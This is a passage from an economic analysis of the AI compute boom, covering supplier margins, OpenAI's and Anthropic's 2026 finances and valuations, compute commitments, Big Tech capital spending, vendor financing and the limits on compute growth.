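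When a cloud company designs its own chips, it keeps part of the profit NVIDIA would have earned. The chips still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so memory makers still earn their profit.

### Turbines, electricity and cooling

NVIDIA's sales per gigawatt have grown from about $18 billion to $40 billion in three generations of chips. Power suppliers earn much less. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt site running at full power all year would pay about $0.5 billion for electricity, compared with $8 billion a year for Vera Rubin equipment if its cost is spread over five years. Because electricity is such a small share of the total cost, Marshall's rule implies that suppliers should be able to raise their prices a great deal before a data centre would buy less.

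Power companies have limited room to raise prices for data centres. Regulators limit what many utilities can charge, other generators sell into the same grid, and a data centre can move to another region or install its own turbines. The owner of a site that already has a grid connection is in a stronger position. At a campus in Ohio, NVIDIA has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's 20-year lease obligations, covering land, power and buildings for 4.25 gigawatts. If $105 billion is close to the full rent, the landlord would receive about $1.2 billion a year for each gigawatt, some of which would pay for construction. NVIDIA expects $150–200 billion from each generation of equipment it installs there.

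Electricity prices have risen sharply in some places. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern American states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting June 2024 to $329 for the year starting June 2026. At that price, a plant receives about $120 million a year for each gigawatt it can reliably supply. Demand from data centres is a major cause of the increase, along with plant closures and changes to PJM's rules. As with DRAM, all users pay the higher price, so households are adding to power plants' profits.

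Turbine makers have full order books but modest margins. By the autumn of 2025, customers had ordered or reserved 62 gigawatts of gas turbines from GE Vernova. The company's margin before interest, tax and depreciation was only about 8% in the third quarter of that year, partly because its wind business was losing money. Turbine makers also report most of their revenue when they deliver the machines, often years after agreeing the price. Profits from a shortage can therefore appear in their accounts long after the shortage began, whereas memory makers' profits rose within months.

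Makers of electrical equipment and cooling do somewhat better. Vertiv had an adjusted operating margin of about 22% in the third quarter of 2025 and a $9.5 billion order backlog. Its products are a small part of a data centre's cost, and a late delivery can leave billions of dollars of chips idle, so customers have reason to pay for reliability. But several other firms make similar equipment and can add production lines much faster than a memory maker can build a factory.

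NVIDIA also influences how much of this equipment a data centre needs. It publishes reference designs for whole buildings, including one that partners assemble inside containers and test before delivery. It also advertises designs that use almost no water for cooling. A cooling firm whose products are part of such a design gets steady orders, but it is less able to raise its prices if NVIDIA can replace it in the next version.

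## Whether model developers can hold on to what they earn

The main chip and memory makers kept well over half of their revenue as operating profit in autumn 2026. Over the same months OpenAI lost more than it took in, and Anthropic came close to breaking even.

### Revenue, losses and the compute bill

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
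| Growth since the previous quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) relays OpenAI's results from investor documents that the Wall Street Journal saw. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes Anthropic's results from the prospectus for its stock market listing.

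The adjusted results leave out share-based pay, which cost OpenAI another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic's also leave out about $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. With everything included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

Compute is Anthropic's largest cost. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue in the third quarter. That was up from 48 cents in the second quarter but down from about $1.60 in 2025. OpenAI does not publish a quarterly figure, but the $50 billion it committed to spending on compute in 2026 averages $12.5 billion a quarter, more than its third-quarter revenue. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors reports that Microsoft alone received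 close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025. Microsoft's portion was more than OpenAI's revenue of $13.07 billion.

The 58 cents also covers research, so Sacra warns against treating the other 42 cents as gross margin. If half of Anthropic's compute went to research, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, serving customers would take only 29 cents of each dollar. Anthropic could then report a large profit by stopping its research, but the profit would not last. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

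These accounts also show scarcity rent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the prospectus attributes the loss mainly to the donation charges and to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. If that compute had been about 12% cheaper, Anthropic would have had no operating loss.

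### Why the two revenue figures are hard to compare

Anthropic counts the full price of sales it makes through cloud companies' marketplaces as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a marketplace and the cloud company keeps $16, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and a $16 expense. A company that counted only its share would report $84 of revenue and the same profit.

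Peterson reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through marketplaces, which kept about 16% of those sales as fees, or almost 8% of Anthropic's total revenue. At the same rates, fees would have been about $1.3 billion in the third quarter, leaving Anthropic with revenue of about $15.7 billion. That is still well above OpenAI's $10 billion, but OpenAI's figure would be higher if it included fees, and Peterson finds too little public information to compare the two companies on the same basis.

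Model developers pay some cloud companies twice for the same customer, once for finding the customer and again for the computing. OpenAI also owes Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

### Working back from a valuation

Investors have valued both companies at far more than their present profits could justify. Peterson asks how much revenue they would need in ten years to be worth those prices. He takes OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion from March 2026 and Anthropic's of $965 billion from May, and solves:

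valuation = present value of ten years of cash + present value of all later cash

Cash here means free cash flow, the part of revenue left after running costs, tax, capital spending and the money tied up in daily business. In the main case:

- Annual revenue starts at $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic, and grows at a constant rate for ten years.
- The cash margin, the share of revenue left as free cash flow, rises steadily from −10% to 25%.
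- After year ten, cash grows by 2% a year for ever.
- Investors require a return of 15% a year, so cash that arrives in ten years is worth about a quarter as much today.

OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten and Anthropic $1.47 trillion, or $2.79 trillion together. OpenAI would have to grow its revenue by 49% a year for a decade, and Anthropic by 41%.

Most of the valuation comes from cash OpenAI would earn after year ten. In year ten it would earn $330 billion in cash, and all its later cash would then be worth about $2.6 trillion. Discounted to today, that is about $640 billion, or 75% of the valuation. The valuation therefore depends heavily on the required return and on how long the profits last.

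| Change to the main case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| Required return of 10% | $0.57 trillion | $0.64 trillion | $1.21 trillion |
| Final cash margin of 40% | $0.80 trillion | $0.88 trillion | $1.68 trillion |
| Both of these | $0.35 trillion | $0.39 trillion | $0.73 trillion |
| Cash after year ten worth half as much | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion | $4.56 trillion |

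Doubling current sales lowers the requirement by only 2–3%. Heavy early losses have a larger effect. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it generates between 2026 and 2030. Adding losses of that size raises its requirement to $1.63 trillion.

Peterson compares these sums with what all customers might spend on AI software and services in 2036, including work that AI completes for them. If customers spent $5 trillion, the two companies would need 56% of it in the main case and 15% under the more favorable assumptions. At $2 trillion, the main case would be impossible because the companies would need 140% of that total.

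Subscriptions would cover only a small part of the revenue required. OpenAI had more than 50 million paying consumers and 9 million paying business users in February 2026. If it had 200 million paying consumers and 100 million paying business users, it would earn about $53 billion a year from subscriptions. Usage-based sales of model access would have to bring in another $295 billion, even under the more favorable assumptions.

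The prices have risen since. In November Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at more than $1.4 trillion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. By Peterson's method, Anthropic alone would need about $2.2 trillion of revenue to justify that valuation in the main case, or $570 billion under the more favorable assumptions.

Anthropic's early cash flow is better than he assumed. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts its free cash flow in the first half of 2026 at about $3.45 billion, or 21% of revenue instead of the assumed −10%. But Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment in that period, because other firms owned most of the hardware it used. It now plans to buy some of its own chips, so the 21% margin may not last.

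### What a valuation can and cannot show

A high valuation shows that investors think a model developer might keep an enormous share of AI's gains, but not that they think it probably will. If they see a 20% chance that a company will be worth $6 trillion and an 80% chance that it will be worth $250 billion, they may reasonably value it at $1.4 trillion today, even though investing at that price carries an 80% chance of losing most of their money.

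The headline valuation can also overstate what investors think the developer is worth. It applies the price of the newest shares to every share, although new investors in a private company often get protections that older shareholders lack. Some investors also sell compute to the developer, so they may accept a higher share price than other investors would.

### Income from drugs, services and advertising

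If selling access is not enough, developers could take a share of what customers create with their models. OpenAI's finance chief has proposed licensing deals and fees that depend on results. Such income costs little to collect, but customers' products would have to earn $660 billion a year for a 5% royalty to supply even a tenth of the $330 billion that OpenAI needs in year ten.

Peterson looks for signs of such income and finds mostly small, early examples. GPT-5 proposed protein experiments that the biotech company Ginkgo ran in its automated laboratory, cutting the cost of making one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, but neither company has published terms that would give OpenAI a royalty. Anthropic has gone further by buying Coefficient Bio, a drug-discovery start-up, so it would own what that team finds but would also have to pay for the trials.

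OpenAI owns part of Thrive Holdings, which buys service businesses, and controls a separate company that helps customers adopt AI. Outside investors in that company reportedly get a return of at least 17.5%, which reduces what is left for OpenAI. Even a service business as large as the consulting firm Accenture, which has about $11 billion of free cash flow, would supply only 3% of the cash OpenAI needs. Advertising is smaller still. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was on course to earn $1 billion a year from advertisements.

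Customers can also replace a developer's models with their own. The robot maker Figure stopped relying on OpenAI because it needed AI that its engineers could keep adapting to its machines. Customers whose products depend on AI have the most to share with a developer, but they also have the strongest reason to replace it.

### Who pays if the compute goes unused

Anthropic has promised its suppliers far more than it earns. The $518 billion in obligations mentioned earlier comes from a September draft of the prospectus, according to Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026). By 10 November the total had reached $900.9 billion, with payments stretching to 2045 and about half due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) finds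 that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total is conditional or can be cancelled. Anthropic therefore has to pay about 76% of that total regardless of usage, slightly less than the earlier 80%.

Anthropic owes three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, according to Sean. The minimum is $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and about $45 billion for Microsoft. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays that company the difference.

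Such terms move the risk of weak demand from the supplier to the developer. On an adjusted basis, Anthropic spent $58 on compute and $27 on everything else for every $100 of revenue in the third quarter, leaving $15. If revenue fell by 20% and Anthropic could cut its compute by the same fraction, it would make about $7, and its suppliers would receive $46. If it had to pay for all the compute, it would lose $5, and its suppliers would still receive $58.

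Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has no similar protection, since its own customers can leave at any time. Just two of them supplied almost a quarter of its revenue in 2025.

The suppliers still bear some risk. They have to deliver the capacity before Anthropic owes them for it, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft has not delivered. Anthropic might also be unable to pay. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the $70.7 billion due over the following year, so it could survive one bad year but not several.

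Anthropic could meet these obligations while growing more slowly than it has recently. If the $70.7 billion were its whole compute bill for the year, revenue would have to grow by about 25% a quarter to keep compute at 58% of revenue. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third.

On the other hand, the commitments spare Anthropic from renting more expensive compute at short notice. Amodei has said that buying too little compute sends customers to competitors and buying too much could leave the company unable to pay for it. He says Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario, with about a 10% chance that growth will be even lower.

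### When compute gets cheaper

If compute became cheaper, a developer's largest cost would fall, but competition might force it to pass the saving on to customers. In the economic model by Qian and colleagues described earlier, the developer and the final customers gain, but the two rival firms that buy from the developer and sell to those customers may lose. Each firm might sell an AI legal assistant, for example. The firm cleans its own legal data, pays the developer to train the AI model further on that data, and then pays again each time a customer uses the assistant.

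The two firms can lose when compute gets cheaper. Suppose each earns $10 million a year, and an upgrade that costs $6 million would win $5 million of business from the other firm. Neither buys it. If cheaper compute cuts the cost to $3 million, each firm buys the upgrade because otherwise it would lose customers to the other. They end up with the same customers as before, but each is left with $7 million. The developer has sold two upgrades, and the firms' customers have better assistants.

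Government policy can also change how profits are divided. In the model, rules that make the two firms compete harder on quality always help customers and the developer but reduce the firms' profits. Rules that make them compete harder on price can raise the firms' profits at the developer's expense.

The developer gains from cheaper compute partly because it has no rival. OpenAI and Anthropic do have rivals, so in this respect they are more like the two legal firms. Each may have to spend its savings from cheaper compute on better models or lower prices just to keep its customers.

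Long contracts could make this worse. If rents halved, a new competitor would pay $29 for compute that Anthropic had already committed to buy for $58. With the same other costs, the competitor could charge $71 for what Anthropic sells at $100 and make the same $15.

### Prices, switching and free models

Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the cost of matching GPT-4 on a set of graduate-level science questions had fallen by a factor of about 40 per year. Prices for the best models have moved less, and in both directions. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its largest model, Opus, from March 2024, then cut the price to $25 in November 2025. A month later, OpenAI charged 40% more for GPT-5.2 than for its predecessor.

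In 2026 price competition spread to the newest models. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively to win business customers, who now provide more than half of its revenue. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, the same usage would have brought in about $17.6 billion instead of $17.0 billion, so the average price fell by only about 3%. That is a small cut for a competitive market, but the $600 million was slightly more than Anthropic's operating loss.

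The effect was much larger for OpenAI on Vercel, a cloud platform that passes developers' requests on to different models. Peterson cites Vercel data showing that the number of tokens going to OpenAI's models there nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but their value at published prices rose by only about 15%. The average price per token therefore fell by about 40%. Part of this drop probably came from customers choosing cheaper models, an effect that the $600 million figure for Anthropic may not include.

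Evidence on switching is mixed. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. The figure would not be that high if customers were leaving in large numbers. But AI use was growing everywhere, so their spending could have risen about as much even if they had also started buying from OpenAI.

Anthropic's growth slowed when rivals' models improved. Mowshowitz attributes part of its weaker third quarter to users' dislike of several Opus models and to OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, customers can shift new spending to another developer within months, even if they don't move their existing systems.

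PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note, argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, while switching costs last longer. In the earlier example of an hour on a chip, a developer whose model produced $15 of research could charge only $1 once a free model produced $14. If switching cost the customer the equivalent of $2 an hour, the developer could charge $3. This protection is strongest with large companies that have built Claude into their systems and weakest with customers that send requests through a service like Vercel.

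Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best freely downloadable models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. Vercel reported in July 2026 that freely downloadable models handled 29% of the volume on its platform. The developer of a closed model can charge a high price mainly for what these models cannot yet do, which is roughly its last few months of progress. If the delay stays the same, faster AI research would widen this lead in capability and customers may pay more for it, while slower progress would narrow it.

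### Owning the chips as well as the model

Google does not pay another cloud company's profit margin when it runs Gemini, and it designs many of its own chips. Anthropic's figures can illustrate how much this could save. Of the $58 that Anthropic pays for compute, about $14 would be profit for a cloud company with Google Cloud's 2025 margin of 24%. If equipment made up 80% of the remaining $44, and in-house equipment cost 65% as much, Google would save another $12, reducing its cost for the same compute to about $32.

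Google's lower cost does not make Gemini $26 more profitable, because while chips are scarce, Google could rent the same ones to Anthropic for $58 and gives up that income by running Gemini on them. Google earns the profit on its chips and data centres either way, and owning them does not make its model better. The lower cost becomes an advantage over other developers once chips are plentiful. Google could then cut its prices without losing money on each sale, while a developer with fixed contracts would still have to pay the old rents.

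Google also depends less than Anthropic on which model customers choose. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, or about $16.5 billion a year, and Google owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. If customers leave Gemini for Claude, Google loses sales but gains as Anthropic's supplier and shareholder. Anthropic has no such compensation if its customers leave for Gemini.

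Google takes on more risk in return, because it has to pay for data centres before it knows whether anyone will fill them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead could be brief, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion. Google does not publish Gemini's profits separately, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the model itself makes money.

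Like Google, both independent developers are moving towards supplying more of their own computing hardware. OpenAI has its Jalapeño chip, and Anthropic is equipping dedicated data centres to replace its expensive short-term compute. If these projects succeed, the developers will keep some of the margin that now goes to cloud companies and chip designers. But they will also own more equipment, which will lose value whether or not customers stay.

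## How long spending and supply can keep growing

Several of the cloud companies that supply OpenAI and Anthropic now spend more on equipment than their businesses bring in, so the revenue loop depends on investors and lenders to make up the difference. It also depends on suppliers building memory factories, power plants and data centres fast enough.

### Spending, commitments and cash

Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta totaled just over $200 billion in 2024, according to Fortune's *Big tech hyperscalers will spend 700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026). SentiSense's *Big Tech's $3 Trillion Hidden AI Commitments Spotlight Investment Surge* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs figures for the big technology companies of $405 billion in 2025, roughly $750 billion in 2026 and almost $1.2 trillion in 2027. Morales's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*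 (2026) cites a similar Financial Times count of $745 billion for 2026. If these figures are comparable, spending doubled in 2025 and will grow by about 85% in 2026 and 60% in 2027.

The companies have promised much more for later years. By late October 2026 Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion in future commitments by the four companies and Oracle, with $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet accounted for more than $1 trillion, almost eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta accounted for more than $800 billion, nearly half of it for data-centre leases of up to 30 years that have not begun. Bloomberg's total includes some items unrelated to data centres, such as content licences, and leaves out existing leases and debt.

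Much of this does not yet appear as debt. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) put the five companies' leases that had not yet begun at $1.09 trillion in August, nearly four times the lease liabilities already on their balance sheets.

Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the third quarter, but its capital spending of $51.4 billion was 121% of the cash its operations generated, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Profit stayed high because most of that spending will be deducted from profit only later, as depreciation. To help cover the gap, Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes that quarter. Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the same quarter, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026), though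 the company still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities.

### How fast revenue has to grow

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter. That is an annual rate of $108 billion, about a seventh of the big companies' capital spending for the year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because much of the spending is for future capacity and the cloud companies also have other customers. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the quarter, and its profit margin widened to 36.2% (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). But some of that revenue comes from model developers, so adding it to theirs would count that part twice.

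A simple example shows how much revenue the equipment needs to earn. It assumes that 60% of the capital spending above goes on chips and other equipment that lasts five years and starts earning the year after purchase, and that spending stops growing after 2027. For every $100 of equipment, customers have to pay $34 a year. About $26 of that repays the purchase price with a 10% return, and $8 covers power, buildings and staff.

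| Year | Equipment bought | Revenue needed from equipment bought since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $243 billion | $41 billion |
| 2026 | $450 billion | $123 billion |
| 2027 | $720 billion | $276 billion |
| 2028 | $720 billion | $521 billion |
| 2030 | $720 billion | $970 billion |
| 2032 | $720 billion | $1,224 billion |

Revenue has to quadruple between 2026 and 2028. It then has to more than double by 2032, even though spending is flat, because the company adds a new batch of equipment each year before the older, smaller batches wear out.

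These sums cover only payments for compute. If every developer spent 58% of its revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, customers would have to pay developers about $1.7 trillion in 2030. The consulting firm Bain reached a similar figure, $2 trillion in annual AI revenue by 2030, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue is growing fast enough for now. At the third quarter's pace, it would rise almost fivefold in a year. But Anthropic's growth has already slowed sharply, and combined revenue would have to keep growing rapidly for several more years to reach the figures in the table.

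Developers have even less time to recover what they spend on a model, because they have to earn most of its revenue before a better one replaces it. Chip owners can keep earning money by running later models on the same chips. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that released versions of models lose value at a rate that would leave about 4% of it after a year.

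### When suppliers finance their customers

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic spent heavily on Amazon's cloud and chips. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* reports that by February 2026 Amazon valued its stake at $60.6 billion. Grogan objects that an ordinary investor would press a start-up to keep its computing bill down, but an investor that is also the start-up's computing supplier benefits when the bill is large. He also thinks such deals push up valuations, because later investors take the supplier's price as a starting point.

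Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which uses the money to buy $10 billion of chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. The chip maker reports $7.5 billion of gross profit. Its $10 billion has come back as revenue, so its cash has fallen by the $2.5 billion it spent making the chips, and it now owns shares in the developer. The profit is real if those shares are worth $10 billion, but if the developer fails, the chip maker has given away chips that cost it $2.5 billion to make.

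Makers of aircraft and farm machinery have long helped customers pay for their products. This is ordinary vendor finance when the customer's own sales will cover the purchase and outside investors put up much of the money on similar terms. But if the customer buys only because the supplier is paying, the supplier's revenue hides weak demand until the support stops.

Anthropic's purchases in the third quarter look like ordinary demand, because its revenue was well above its compute bill. Of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May, only $15 billion was money that large cloud companies had already promised, according to Peterson. OpenAI's revenue doesn't yet cover its compute budget, so it depends more on investors. But that revenue is growing fast, so its customers' demand is real.

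NVIDIA has invested in many companies besides these two. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* (2026) cites PitchBook's count of 296 NVIDIA venture deals since 2023, more than a third of them in 2026. NVIDIA backed nearly one in three of the AI start-ups founded since 2023 that are now worth over $1 billion. In August it signed preliminary agreements with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for data centres and chips. Those investors have reason to check whether customers will pay if they bear the losses themselves, but NVIDIA takes back much of the risk if it guarantees the customers' payments, as it has done for OpenAI's lease in Ohio.

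One customer's promise can support borrowing by several firms. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in unfilled orders at the large cloud companies. The cloud companies lease data centres to meet those orders. According to Morgan Stanley researchers cited in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026), data-centre builders can then borrow against the leases before the cloud companies have paid anything. If OpenAI could not pay, the cloud company would still owe the rent, so the builder's lenders would be fairly safe. The cloud company would have to find another tenant or take the loss.

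### The first limit: memory and packaging

Higher spending cannot immediately increase the supply of parts. According to 董, SK Hynix told analysts in October that memory supply would fall short of demand until 2030, and that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029. The second claim is weaker than it sounds because it includes orders still under negotiation as well as signed contracts.

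SK Hynix also stands to gain if people believe this forecast. Customers who expect a long shortage are more willing to sign five-year contracts and pay deposits, and the company told the same analysts that its shares were undervalued. If the forecast leads all three memory makers to build more factories, the extra supply could help end the shortage sooner than predicted.

The evidence for a shortage in the next year or two is stronger. SK Hynix expects the industry's DRAM supply to grow by about 25% in 2027, and cites forecasts that cloud companies' capital spending will grow by more than 60%. If memory's share of that spending and AI's share of all DRAM both stay the same, the price of DRAM has to rise by about 28%. AI will probably take a larger share of DRAM, leaving less for phones and PCs, which would make the price increase smaller.

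Other chip makers face the same limit. Intel said shortages of packaging, memory and other components held back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026).

### Power and local opposition

Power could become the tightest limit once more chips arrive. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* describes two data centres in Silicon Valley that sat idle because local utilities could not connect them. But SK Hynix cites a forecast that the power capacity approved for cloud companies will more than double in 2027. Approved capacity may still be connected late, but if the forecast is roughly right, memory will hold back AI more than power does that year.

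Residents can also stop a data centre from being built. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's finding that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Companies have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. That is only about 6% of the big technology companies' capital spending for 2024 to 2026, and some of the projects may have moved elsewhere. Delay may be the bigger problem, since a company that loses a site has to start again with land, permits and a grid connection.

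Delays limit how fast compute can grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but are more likely to pay for a tenfold one and see what it earns before deciding whether to continue. Larger projects also take longer to build. Compute grows fivefold a year if each tenfold step takes 17 months, but only about 2.2-fold if each step takes three years.

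### Finance

Alphabet plans to raise its capital spending from about $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. Its operations generated roughly $42 billion in the third quarter, or about $170 billion a year. If that grew by 25%, the rate at which its revenue has been growing, it would still fall almost $90 billion short of the planned spending for 2027. In June Alphabet announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares. It could probably do this again, but existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company each time.

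Investors have begun to object to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after its third-quarter results, although slower growth in its search business was also a reason. Meta's fell 7% even though its revenue beat analysts' expectations. SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm dropped its plans to go public, citing volatile markets and falling chip shares.

Weaker borrowers will run out of options sooner. Oracle was the first large technology company whose AI data centres pushed its free cash flow below zero, and it does not expect positive free cash flow again until 2028. In the meantime, it wants suppliers to provide credit and customers to pay in advance. This would let Oracle keep building, but its suppliers and customers would have to find the cash.

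### The size of the economy

The economy's output limits how much investors can spend on AI, however willing they are. Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, makes this argument in a forthcoming paper, *Running out of GDP*. In their summary of the argument, Cunningham and colleagues say that productivity may grow too slowly to support continued investment in AI research.

Capital spending of $750 billion is 2.5% of a $30 trillion economy, which is roughly the size of the American one. If the spending grew by 60% a year and the economy by 5%, spending would reach 10% of the economy in a little over three years and exceed the whole economy in about nine. Long before then, people would have to give up too much housing, health care and other investment.

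AI could raise this limit by making the economy grow faster. But once spending had reached a ceiling of, say, 10% of output, it could keep growing by 60% a year only if the economy also grew by 60% a year. The limit is therefore strongest if AI improves quickly at research but slowly at most other work.

Cheaper chips would also sustain compute growth for a while. If NVIDIA and the memory makers halved their prices, the same budget would buy twice as many chips. After that one-time gain, compute could grow only through bigger budgets or better performance per dollar. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that compute growth would fall from about 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year once funding stopped growing.

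### What slower compute growth would do to AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much such a slowdown would delay AI progress. They measure progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, expressed as the time a person would need. In their model:

growth in task length = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute

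γ is the percentage by which task length increases when training compute increases by 1%. The 1 in brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the effect of extra experiments, which lead to better algorithms. As in Jones's equation, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. If these values stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length.

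To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of free models, each with several sizes trained in much the same way. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each set of results. The relationship weakened somewhat for the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

In a projection based on OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, compute growth slows from about 2028, and AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay relative to the old trend is seven years, because higher reliability takes longer to reach and more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown begins. The delays are longer still if larger models gain less from extra compute, for which the test gave weak evidence.

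These dates are outdated because AI has since progressed faster, so the proportional result is more useful. Task length has recently doubled every four months. At that rate, AI would take about 15 months to get from the 12-hour tasks of early 2026 to month-long ones, which are about 14 times as long. If compute growth halved immediately, it would take about 30 months.

The model assumes that compute, not research labour, limits the search for better algorithms. This assumption rules out a software explosion, so the model cannot be evidence against one. Including human staff changes the result little. If staff numbers grew at their usual rate, halving compute growth would slow progress by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI researchers could make up for scarce experiments, the slowdown would be much smaller.

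### Two ways supplier profits could fall

Suppliers' profits could fall if the revenue loop slows and customers order less, or if new factories end the shortage, even while AI keeps growing. Suppose a memory maker sells 100 stacks for $100 each, and each costs $20 to make. Its operating margin is 80%, like SK Hynix's. The price halves in both of the other cases below.

| Case | Stacks sold | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
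|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | 100 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| New factories end the shortage | 150 | $7,500 | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Orders drop | 70 | $3,500 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

The last row assumes that costs do not fall with sales, because the maker still has to pay for its factories.

A chip supplier's orders can fall even while its customers keep adding chips. Suppose a cloud company's annual chip purchases have grown by 50% a year to $100 billion. If each chip lasts five years, the company now owns chips that cost about $260 billion, and about $20 billion worth will wear out in the next year. If growth in that total slowed from 50% to 20%, the company would buy $52 billion of additional chips and $20 billion of replacements, so the supplier's orders would fall by 28%, to $72 billion. If the company only replaced worn-out chips, orders would fall by 80%.

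In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than they needed, and equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy more equipment. When many of those customers failed after 2000, the suppliers lost orders and money they had lent. Internet traffic kept growing, but better equipment let each fibre carry more of it, so much of the new fibre stayed unused for years. More efficient AI software could similarly leave chips idle.

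The AI boom differs from the telecoms boom in important ways. High rental prices suggest that AI chips are in use, and the largest buyers have very profitable older businesses, which many of the failed telecoms companies did not. Chips also wear out or become obsolete much sooner than fibre. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that short-lived equipment needs frequent replacement, so suppliers would keep some orders after the growth stopped. But owners of unused chips would have much less time than owners of unused fibre to wait for demand to return.

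Memory makers have more often lost their profits because of new supply, since they expanded when prices were high and their factories opened at about the same time. SK Hynix's long-term contracts should soften the next fall in prices, but they leave almost half of its capacity uncovered. The company had about $74 billion more cash than debt in September, so it is also better able to survive a downturn.

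If factories ended the shortage, the revenue loop would strengthen because each dollar of AI revenue would buy more compute. Developers could then improve their models faster, while their suppliers earned less. If orders dropped because customers would not pay for AI, compute would also become cheap, but the loop would weaken because developers would have less money to buy it.

### Signs to watch

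Falling memory prices or chip rents would fit either outcome, so other figures have to distinguish them.

| Sign | If the loop is slowing | If new factories are ending the shortage |
|---|---|---|
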